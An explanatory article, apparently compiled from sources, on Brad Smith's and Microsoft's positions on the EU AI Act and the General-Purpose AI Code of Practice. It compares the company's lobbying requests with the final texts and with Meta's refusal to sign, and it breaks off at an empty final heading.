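# Brad Smith on the EU AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

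## What are the AI Act and the Code of Practice, and why does Brad Smith's view of them matter?

Brad Smith, a lawyer who joined Microsoft in 1993, is the company's vice chair and president and its main public voice on regulation. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that develop AI models can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the Act, and Microsoft has signed.

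Smith's opinion of these two texts matters because Microsoft has several interests in them. The company develops its own models, such as the Phi family. Its cloud business, Azure, rents out computing power and access to other developers' models. It holds a large stake in OpenAI, whose GPT models power many of Microsoft's Copilot assistants. It also sells software to European banks, hospitals and ministries, which can have their own duties when they use AI. These interests can conflict. A disclosure rule that costs Microsoft money as a developer may help it as a buyer of someone else's model, and a European customer who is unsure whether a product is lawful may not buy it at all. A remark by Smith for or against a rule is therefore hard to judge without knowing who would have to comply with it.

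### How general-purpose models entered the law

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI according to the harm they could do. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It permits high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, if the companies behind them manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. Lighter transparency rules cover chatbots and synthetic media. Some duties fall on deployers, the organisations that use a system in their own work. As Nathalie Smuha explains in her introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, public authorities must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, and so must anyone who uses one to judge creditworthiness or price insurance. Many of Microsoft's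 customers are organisations of this kind.

General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because their developers cannot know whether a customer will use them to draft birthday cards or to screen job applicants. The 2021 proposal had no rules for such models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added some in its position of 6 December 2022, a week after the release of ChatGPT. Its text would have applied certain high-risk requirements to "general purpose AI systems" and left the Commission to work out the details later.

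The European Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, proposing a new Article 28b on foundation models, its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The article would have required providers, the companies that develop such models and put them on the market, to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, document their models and register them in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

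The three institutions settled their differences in a trilogue, the closed negotiation that produces the final text of most EU laws. Foundation models were among the hardest points to agree on. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties, and Microsoft made its own requests during the talks. The deal of 9 December 2023 kept the duties binding but reserved the heavier ones for the most capable models. It also kept codes of practice as a way for companies to show that they comply with the law.

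Formal adoption took another half year. European Sources Online dates the Parliament's endorsement to 13 March 2024, the Council's to 21 May, the signing to 13 June and publication to 12 July. Press reports sometimes wrongly give June 2024, when the Act was signed, as the month it took effect.

### What every model provider owes

The final text replaces the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which it defines as a model that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission has published guidelines with a rough numerical test for this. A model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. There can be exceptions, both for models that meet the test and for models that don't. The guidelines are not binding, since only the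 EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Article 53 contains the duties common to all these providers. They must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises them) on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
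- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Under the information duty, Microsoft must give information to customers who build on Phi, and it can demand the same from OpenAI when it builds Copilot on a GPT model. Adapting a supplier's model seldom changes these roles, because under the Commission's guidelines a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

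Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the two documentation duties. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models in the Act's top class.

### The systemic-risk threshold

That top class consists of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 51 defines them by their "high impact capabilities", which the Commission's guidelines explain as capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total.

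A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic on a computer chip, such as a multiplication of two numbers. The threshold is a one followed by 25 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would need about twelve days to get there. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

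where parameters are the values a model adjusts as it learns and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes out at 9 × 10^24, just under the line. Double the parameters and the total is 1.8 × 10^25, well over it. Microsoft's own Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters and roughly 10 trillion tokens, lands near 8 × 10^23. On this estimate it is a general-purpose model, but it is more than ten times too small for the presumption.

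Computation is only a proxy for capability, so the Act allows for errors in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models in the top class. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong there, but it must still notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. If the Commission rejects the provider's argument, the extra duties count from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission must also update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. In the July 2026 text of the Act, it was still 10^25.

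Article 55 adds four duties for this class. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article does not require providers to let outsiders do the testing. The Parliament's draft had called for independent experts, and the question arose again when experts turned Article 55 into detailed practice.

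### The Code of Practice

The Code exists to add detail to vague requirements in the AI Act, such as an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", which compliance departments would otherwise have to interpret themselves. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office to chair four working groups wrote the Code. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), the groups began work in October 2024. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk, with one group each for identification and assessment, technical mitigation, and governance.

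The first draft of the Code appeared on 14 November 2024. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that it drew 354 written submissions and that the chairs also heard from model providers in separate workshops. Further drafts followed on 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. By then around 1,000 stakeholders were taking part, including representatives of the member states. Companies like Microsoft therefore had months to argue over the wording before anyone asked them to sign.

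The final version of the Code came out on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The Transparency chapter is largely a standard form for documenting a model. The Copyright chapter turns the duty to have a copyright policy into specific practices, such as having web crawlers obey machine-readable instructions not to crawl a site. Both chapters apply to all model providers. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, and it is by far the most demanding. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none.

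Signing the Code has a narrower legal effect than the word "compliance" suggests. Under the current law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate that it meets its duties until a harmonised standard, a formal European technical norm, is available. Unlike following the Code, following such a standard brings a presumption of conformity, so the regulator starts by assuming that the company complies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, confirms in a recital that codes of practice have "limited legal effect".

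A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, has the same duties as one that signs, but must prove its compliance differently. A signatory can point to the Code, which the European Commission and the member states' AI Board have already judged adequate, while a non-signatory must show "alternative adequate means" and persuade the Commission that they suffice. The Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. It also said it would not treat their incomplete implementation as a breach during the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026.

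Companies can also sign only some chapters, but they lose the benefit for the ones they leave out. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Microsoft among the full signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright some other way.

### Enforcement, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

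Model providers' duties began a year before the Commission could penalise breaches. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved several other dates, resulting in the schedule below.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; transparency rules |
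| 2 December 2026 | New ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

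Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Microsoft, 3% of fiscal 2025 revenue (about $282 billion) would be about $8.5 billion. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

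The Omnibus gave most of its relief to the makers and users of high-risk systems. Legislators said this was because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They also softened the duty to train staff in AI and extended some concessions for small firms to slightly larger ones. They did not change the central rules for model providers in Articles 51, 53 and 55, or the article on fines. The only direct change to the Code's position is minor. The Commission can no longer approve a code by a formal implementing act, and now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

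A less noticed amendment gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials may inspect business premises in these cases. The AI Office would normally supervise an assistant built on Microsoft's own model, while national authorities would normally supervise one built on an OpenAI model, because Microsoft does not control OpenAI. If Microsoft put the OpenAI-based assistant inside Bing or LinkedIn, the AI Office would supervise it, because both services are large enough to fall under its authority.

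## What did Smith and Microsoft ask for while the Act was negotiated in 2023?

Smith set out Microsoft's public position on the AI Act in a keynote speech in Brussels on 29 June 2023, two weeks after the Parliament had voted for its rules on foundation models. He put the same ideas into an essay, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023). The core of his position was the five-point blueprint for governing AI that Microsoft had published in May. *Microsoft president goes to Europe to shape AI regulation debate* (Foo, 2023) reported that Smith was repeating in Brussels what he had already said in Washington.

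The five points were government-led safety frameworks, safety brakes for critical infrastructure, a legal framework that follows the layers of the technology, transparency along with access for academics, and public-private partnerships. All but the last led to a request, or at least an opinion, about the Act.

### What Smith supported in public

Smith wrote "We fully support this" about the duty of developers of high-risk systems to manage risk, which involves testing a system, reducing its risks as far as possible and monitoring it once customers use it. He wrote the same about telling people when they are dealing with an AI and making artificially generated content easy to identify. He also promised that Microsoft would, without waiting for the law, test all its AI systems before release and attach metadata to images and videos from Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator so that users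 could check their origin.

Risk management and chatbot notices were fairly easy to support, since both had been in the Commission's proposal since 2021. By the summer of 2023 the harder argument was over foundation models, and Smith was less specific about those. He wanted the law to attach obligations to powerful models, "with a focus on a defined class of highly capable foundation models", and to match the obligations to each model's risk. He also wanted obligations for operators of the data centres behind the models. He did not say which duties in the Parliament's new Article 28b he accepted, and he did not mention copyright.

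Some of his proposals went beyond the Act. He wanted safety brakes, fail-safe mechanisms like those in lifts and high-speed trains, for AI that controls power grids, water systems or city traffic. Governments would define which systems need a brake, and the law would require operators to build it in and test it regularly. As a second layer of protection, these systems could run only in licensed data centres. The closest rules in the final Act are those on human oversight, under which people should be able to interrupt a high-risk system.

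Smith also wanted licensing for highly capable models, but he proposed it for a voluntary G7 code rather than asking the EU to write it into the Act. The G7 countries would then carry it over into their national systems. The Act does not require a licence, so a company can release a model in Europe without asking permission.

Underlying these requests was a principle Smith argued for, that the rules on designing, deploying and using AI should bind whoever is closest to the decision in question, because that person or company knows the context. For example, if a hospital uses an AI assistant to summarise patient records, the developer decides how to train and test the model, while the hospital decides which records go in and whether a doctor checks the summary. Each would answer for its own decisions. Smith admitted that this is harder than it sounds, and much of the criticism of Microsoft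 concerns how the company wanted to divide these duties.

In an interview that day, Smith told Pitchers that Microsoft had so far been "encouraged" by the EU's legislation (*Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*). He expected a voluntary international code on AI to become mandatory, and thought this would be good once governments had got the code right.

### What Microsoft told officials

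Officials heard a more detailed version, and the main account of it is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023 during the trilogue. The Observatory, which calls itself a "research and campaign group" in Schyns's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), campaigns against corporate lobbying. In *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, published in December 2023, it urged lawmakers to put "public interest over corporate greed".

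The documents the Observatory obtained are still valuable because trilogues take place in private, but they are only part of the record. The trilogue papers came from freedom of information requests to the Swedish government, and the Observatory mostly quotes Microsoft's papers a few words at a time. Members of the European Parliament do not have to answer such requests, so there is little information on what Microsoft told them.

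Microsoft had many opportunities to make its case. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society groups and one with academics. Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings, two thirds of them with industry. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most. These counts measure access, but not what the lobbyists said or whether it changed anyone's mind.

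The busiest month in the Parliament was March 2023, when its negotiators were considering strict rules for general-purpose AI. According to minutes of a meeting with the Commission that month, Microsoft wanted regulation to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Under such a law, OpenAI would have had no obligations for GPT-4 itself, and all the obligations would have fallen on whoever turned it into, for example, a tool for scoring loan applicants. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, told the Observatory that members of Microsoft's ethics team had pushed for voluntary commitments over mandatory ones.

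By September the Parliament had voted for duties on the models themselves, and Microsoft was bargaining over their content. It told member states that it preferred the Parliament's "more targeted approach" to the Council's, which in its view would class many low-risk general-purpose systems as high-risk. It then asked for a number of changes:

- remove the references to independent experts, whom the Parliament wanted providers to involve in testing;
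- exempt foundation models that a company has not placed on the market;
- drop the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome";
- limit transparency rules to "image, audio and video";
- replace "environmental impact" with "energy efficiency" in the reporting duties.

Some of these requests concerned areas where the industry's practice was weak. A Stanford University study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that providers largely fell short of the requirements in the Parliament's draft, with many models scoring especially low on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use.

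The Parliament proposed letting a provider opt out of the high-risk rules if it notified the authorities that its system posed no significant harm. Microsoft supported the opt-out but opposed the notification requirement, arguing that regulators lacked the staff to handle it. It suggested that companies instead keep their assessments and show them on request. The Act adopted in 2024 largely followed this approach, but it also required these providers to register their systems in an EU database.

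On 13 October Microsoft sent governments an updated position, asking for the Act to focus "only on the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". Four days later the press reported the negotiators' plan for a special top tier, and the Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. That may be true, but the request's focus on the most capable models is not evidence of it, because Smith had publicly called for a focus on highly capable models in June. The October position added the word "only", which ruled out the lighter duties on other models that Smith's wording had left room for.

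In its own October paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google proposed regulating general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications and leaving the most advanced models to a code of practice, whereas Microsoft accepted duties for those models in the Act itself. The companies hardly differed on copyright. Google called disclosure "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta, which sent governments a 134-page table of suggested amendments, thought the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright".

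Google's paper asks negotiators to reject the tier for "general purpose systems at scale". Corporate Europe Observatory reports instead that Google wanted them to reject the tier for advanced foundation models. The Observatory's paraphrases of Microsoft therefore call for some caution where it quotes only a few words.

### How the requests fared

The March request failed outright, because Articles 53 and 55 regulate models even before anyone builds an application on them. The table compares six later requests with the Act. "Met" means that the binding text matches Microsoft's request, whatever the reason. France, Germany and Italy also wanted lighter rules for models, the US government had sent its own suggestions, and the published papers do not establish whose arguments decided a particular clause.

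| Microsoft's request | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove references to independent experts | Article 55 requires adversarial testing, but not by outsiders; Recital 114 mentions external testing as an option | Met |
| Exempt models not placed on the market | Duties begin with placing on the market, but the term is broad and the exemption for internal use has exceptions | Partly met |
| Drop copyright disclosure | Article 53 requires a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Refused |
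| Limit transparency to image, audio and video | Article 50 covers chatbots and generated text as well | Refused |
| Report energy efficiency, not environmental impact | Annex XI requires documentation of energy consumption only | Partly met |
| Put duties on only the most capable models | Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models; Articles 51 and 55 add duties for the top class | Partly met |

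Microsoft's clearest success concerned the use of independent experts. Under *Recital 114*, as the European Commission reproduces it, providers should test their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which leaves the choice largely to them. The Code of Practice later narrowed that choice for companies that sign it.

The exemption for models that are not placed on the market is narrower than Microsoft might have hoped. A company that builds a model into its own product has placed that model on the market, even if it never sells the model separately. Purely internal use is exempt only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The exemption never covers a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A small model that Microsoft uses only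 to sort its own office documents could therefore be exempt, but a model that powers Copilot could not.

The final Act imposed a wider copyright-related duty than the one Microsoft had opposed. The Parliament's draft covered only generative models and copyrighted material, but Article 53 of the final Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to summarise its training content, copyrighted or not. The European Commission says one purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders exercise their rights.

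Article 50's transparency duties also cover text chatbots. DLA Piper (2026) counts four duties in the article, two for providers and two for deployers. One of the provider duties is to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and Microsoft has that duty for Copilot. The only exception, in the text that Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces, is for cases where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

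The final environmental requirement is closer to Microsoft's position. Annex XI (European Parliament and Council, 2024) requires providers to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model", and a provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computation used. The annex does not mention water or emissions, and providers need not publish the documentation. Still, the figure is for total consumption, which can be high even for a very efficient model if the model is large enough.

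The dispute over which models to cover ended in a compromise. The 10^25 threshold in the European Commission's *Article 51* creates the kind of top class that Smith described in June, and the heaviest duties apply only to models in that class. But the basic duties also cover models far below the threshold, which Microsoft's October request would have left out.

### Do the speech and the papers conflict?

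Smith called in June for duties on highly capable models. Microsoft's papers from September and October are mostly consistent with that, since they accept such duties while trying to narrow them. Microsoft's position changed more between March, when it wanted the law not to regulate the technology, and the blueprint in May. The Observatory's account doesn't show whether Smith wrote or approved the papers.

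Transparency is the exception. Smith "fully" supported telling users that they are interacting with an AI. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft then asked to limit that requirement to images, audio and video, which would have exempted text chatbots. If the paraphrase is right, the company was privately asking governments to narrow a rule that its president had praised in public. Microsoft may have meant only the separate rule on labelling generated content. Even then, its paper asked for less than Smith's speech, which had endorsed that rule without an exception for text, although the deepfakes he gave as his main worry were audio-visual.

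Microsoft's position on independent testing is less clear. Smith suggested that public authorities buying high-risk systems could require suppliers to prove through third-party audits that they meet international standards. Three months later Microsoft wanted outside experts left out of the rules for foundation models. The two positions are compatible if one thinks that auditors need an agreed standard. Google made a similar argument in October, saying that red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) had no settled standards, that qualified testers were scarce, and that a tester who worked for several companies might learn the secrets of each. The few words that the Observatory quotes don't make clear whether Microsoft had the same reasons.

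### Did Microsoft push the burden onto deployers?

Corporate Europe Observatory describes the September requests as the "same old Big Tech attempt" to avoid external controls and make deployers, rather than the creators of the technology, responsible for compliance. In *A Balancing Act* (2021), Microsoft had already asked for the Act to recognise "deployers" as a separate group and to put accountability on "those closest to the potentially impacted citizens", because suppliers often cannot see how customers use their services. Microsoft gave the example of a restaurant that buys a text analytics service. The restaurant can use it to scan customer reviews, which is harmless enough, or to scan the CVs of job applicants, which could affect their rights.

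In this example, that would be the restaurant. But a restaurant can't inspect the training data for bias or retrain the model if it finds any, so a rule that holds it responsible may not help the job applicants much. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models made a similar point during the trilogue, calling it "myopic" to place all burdens on downstream developers, partly because model providers often have more bargaining power in contract negotiations (Stanford CRFM, 2023).

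Microsoft's defenders can reply that it never asked for all the burdens to fall downstream, at least not after March. Even in 2021 Microsoft said that suppliers should test their systems, be transparent and have governance procedures. By 2023 Smith spoke of those closest to decisions on "design" as well as use, which includes the developer, and he wanted obligations on the models themselves. Someone can support such duties and still think a particular clause is badly written. For example, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, welcomed the Parliament's clause on independent experts but warned in *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* that without criteria for independence it could become a "performative check-box exercise".

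This reply works better for some requests than for others. Mozilla complained that the clause on experts was too vague, which is a reason to tighten it. The Observatory reports that the US government suggested experts need be only "sufficiently" independent, which would have loosened it. Microsoft wanted the references to experts and to copyright disclosure removed. Those requests concern whether a duty should exist, so calling them disputes over wording is too generous.

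On the other hand, neither request would have given deployers more work. The most useful duty for them is probably the one that requires providers to explain a model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. None of the September requests that the Observatory quotes would have removed this duty, but the October request would have removed it for every model outside the top class. This would have made no difference for open-source models below that class, which the final Act exempts from the duty anyway. But a company building on a smaller proprietary model would have had to get the information by contract, and the Stanford researchers expected the provider to have more bargaining power.

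## Why did Smith say Microsoft would likely sign the Code when Meta refused?

Smith commented on the Code in a short interview with Reuters on 18 July 2025, eight days after the final text appeared. Foo, in *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, quotes him as saying, "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents." He also said that Microsoft's goal was "to find a way to be supportive" and that it welcomed "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry".

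Smith's forecast that Microsoft would likely sign was conditional on reading the documents. He did not praise or criticise any measure in the Code, or say whether Microsoft would sign all three chapters. He also did not say which documents he still had to read, and more were still coming out. According to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025), the Commission published its guidelines for model providers on the day of the interview and the template for training summaries six days later.

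The engagement that Smith welcomed had begun before there was a draft. Bertuzzi (2024), in *AI model providers quizzed ahead of EU code of practice's first draft*, reported that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were among the providers asked in October 2024 about their existing practices and what they could do in future. Smith's remark does not make clear whether he thought the engagement had produced a good text, but Microsoft had put its opinion of the drafts in writing.

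### What Microsoft wanted changed

Microsoft sent the German economy ministry two papers on the drafts, a two-page one on 10 February 2025 and a five-page one on 8 April. Both are in the German parliament's lobby register and neither names its author, but the register's entry, *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2025), lists them as the company's own submissions. The entry also lists Smith among nine people who lobby for the German subsidiary, but that doesn't show that he wrote or approved either paper.

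Addressing them to Berlin made sense because the chairs were consulting the member states on the drafts. The April paper went out nine days after the chairs' deadline for written comments, which was 30 March according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

In its February paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft complained that the duties for all model providers went beyond the Act and put trade secrets at risk. It also objected to committing a fixed percentage of engineering hours, which it thought would lock in current methods of risk assessment instead of encouraging better, more automated ones. By April it saw improvements, especially on transparency, but *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* still contains a long list of requests.

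Some of the changes Microsoft wanted were to the form providers use to document a model. Under the third draft, providers would report the number of data points used in training, and Microsoft wanted to give a range instead. It also wanted to delete the question about inference, the computation a model performs each time it answers a user, arguing that the Act covers only the computation used to develop a model. In February it had also argued that there was no standard way to measure the rest.

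The larger requests concerned models with systemic risk. Microsoft wanted external assessment to be optional because the science of testing was young and there were few qualified assessors. It also wanted no duty to report "near misses", cases where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Act mentions only confirmed incidents, and Microsoft said that a wider duty would have unclear limits and take resources away from responding to actual incidents.

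Microsoft also asked the drafters to distinguish models from systems. A model such as GPT-4 becomes part of a system when a company adds features such as an interface, search or file access. Microsoft argued that the Act already regulates systems separately, so a model's provider should not have to test every way others might use it. This resembles Smith's 2023 principle that rules should bind whoever is closest to a decision. Microsoft used the same distinction to argue for taking harmful manipulation off the list of systemic risks. It said that whether an AI manipulates people depends heavily on the product around the model, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative systems.

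### How far the final Code met these requests

The table compares seven of the April requests with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* and the final Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. "Met" means the same as it did for the 2023 requests. The chairs received 336 submissions on the second draft alone, so a match does not prove that Microsoft persuaded them.

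| Microsoft's request | Final Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make external assessment optional | Required before release, with two exceptions | Refused |
| Give ranges for training data | Two significant figures for the AI Office, one for national authorities | Partly met |
| Drop computation used for inference | Still on the form | Refused |
| Remove harmful manipulation from the systemic risks | Still one of four risks that every signatory must assess | Refused |
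| Make near-miss reports voluntary | Near-miss data required only where connected to a serious incident | Partly met |
| Treat the system around a model as optional context | Tests must match the model's expected use | Refused |
| Drop the early adequacy assessment of each model | No such assessment | Met |

The dispute over data counts was smaller than Microsoft's phrase "exact numbers" suggests. A provider that trained on 14.8 trillion tokens would report 15 trillion if rounding to two significant figures, or 10 trillion if rounding to one. The form by Oliver and Bommasani (2025) in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* called for two significant figures without distinguishing between authorities, so the final version gives national authorities a much rougher number.

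Microsoft had a reasonable legal point about inference, because Annex XI of the Act requires information on the computation used to train a model but does not mention the computation used to run it. However, the annex also requires the model's energy consumption, without limiting that to training. The final Transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, puts the question about inference under the heading "Energy consumption (during training and inference)", so a broad reading of the annex could support it.

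Microsoft's case on manipulation was weaker, although a chatbot with a memory and a friendly voice may influence people more than the bare model would. The ban in Article 5 applies to systems, and enforcing it would not show whether a new model is unusually persuasive before companies start building on it. The Code also defines the risk fairly narrowly, as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

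Microsoft's success on adequacy assessments was important. Under the third draft, providers would have had to send the AI Office capability forecasts, likely risks and plans for reducing those risks four weeks after first notifying it of a model. Microsoft objected that most models would still be in training at that point, so the information would be incomplete and misleading. The final Code keeps a four-week deadline only for the provider's general safety framework. The report on each model is due when the model reaches the market, and the AI Office can allow a provider acting in good faith another 15 business days to submit the full version.

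Other changes also favoured Microsoft. The drafters cut the commitments for models with systemic risk from 16 to ten, after Microsoft had called them "lengthy, overlapping, and convoluted". They dropped the requirement to specify where a model's architecture departs from the standard one, information Microsoft considered a trade secret. The AI Office can still request a detailed description of the architecture, and a provider may have to summarise in its report a new design that materially advances the state of the art.

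Copyright is harder to assess. Many websites opt out of text and data mining through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) calls this use controversial because robots.txt was not designed for that purpose. For example, a photographer whose picture appears on someone else's website may have no control over that site's file.

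The third draft (European Commission, 2025) required crawlers to obey robots.txt and providers to make "best efforts" to follow other machine-readable opt-outs. Microsoft's one-sentence request for a change, about "removing limitations on how the opt-out can be expressed", can mean either more accepted formats or fewer. According to a page that reproduces the European Commission's copyright chapter, the final wording drops "best efforts" and commits signatories to complying with other appropriate protocols, such as metadata attached to a file. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that these are protocols that standards bodies have adopted or that are state of the art and technically implementable. The final duty is firmer than the draft's, but the range of formats it covers has clearer limits.

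The Code's text had changed in Microsoft's favour before Smith spoke, mainly by reducing paperwork and protecting some trade secrets. On 12 July the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that represents Microsoft, welcomed the Code's "additional flexibility" and better fit with the Act, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

Most of the refusals concerned the Safety and Security chapter. They may have had little effect on Microsoft at the time, because its own Phi-4 was far below the threshold for systemic risk. They would matter more if Microsoft trained a much larger model, and being both developer and seller would then be a disadvantage. A signatory that builds its own model into its products must also monitor the model there, which is the kind of system-level duty Microsoft had tried to avoid.

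### Meta's objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's refusal on LinkedIn on the day of Smith's interview. As Foo reports, Kaplan argued that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He said this overreach would "throttle" the development and release of the most advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. He added that Meta shared the concerns of a group of 45 European companies.

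External assessment is a good test of the claim about scope, because Recital 114 of the Act also accepts internal testing, while the Code requires signatories to have models with systemic risk tested externally before release. The evaluators must be financially independent of the company and free from its control. The signatory must give them enough time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safety measures. Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

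The exceptions for models similar to a safe one and for failed searches have conditions. A search must start early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that finds nobody qualified must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless it is similarly safe, and must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. Signatories can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

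On this measure Kaplan was right that the Code goes further than the Act, because the recital leaves the choice of method to the provider. A defender of the Code could say that turning vague duties into particular practices requires choosing between methods that the Act leaves open, which is a fair defence of having a detailed code. The better answer to Kaplan is that the Code is voluntary. Meta could decline this commitment and try to show that its internal testing was good enough, although the AI Office might well judge that testing against the Code.

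Three months earlier, Microsoft had made two of Kaplan's three points in its April paper, arguing that mandatory external assessment "goes beyond the scope of the AI Act" and "creates legal uncertainty". Microsoft proposed encouraging outside assessment only if a model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them and qualified assessors were available. The exceptions in the final Code roughly cover the first and last of these conditions. But having good in-house experts, the condition most useful to a company of Microsoft's size, does not exempt a signatory.

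Microsoft's use of Recital 114 is a little awkward, because in February it had criticised the drafters for treating recitals as enforceable obligations. The two arguments are compatible, since a recital can help interpret an article without creating a new duty. Still, Microsoft was relying on a recital that left companies a choice after objecting to the use of recitals that added work.

The Code gives some support to Kaplan's point about legal uncertainty, since it states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory could do everything in the Code and still face questions from the regulator. But a company that doesn't sign has no more certainty, because it has to work out for itself what will satisfy the AI Office.

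The prediction about European companies is difficult to test, and the remarks that Reuters quotes offer no evidence for it. Some of those companies also stand to gain from the Code, which normally gives signatories at most 14 days to answer requests for information from businesses building on their models. The third draft required them to answer "in a timely manner". This deadline also helps Microsoft, as a customer of OpenAI.

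In July 2025, the two companies therefore differed less in their opinion of the text than in how they were prepared to respond to it. Even in its April criticism, Microsoft saw "potential for the Code to provide an agile and practical method" of showing compliance. It asked for amendments and got some of them, and Smith then said the company wanted to be supportive. This suggests that Microsoft was inclined to sign a flawed code before it saw the final one, though neither Smith nor the papers specify what would have made it refuse.

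### Who signed

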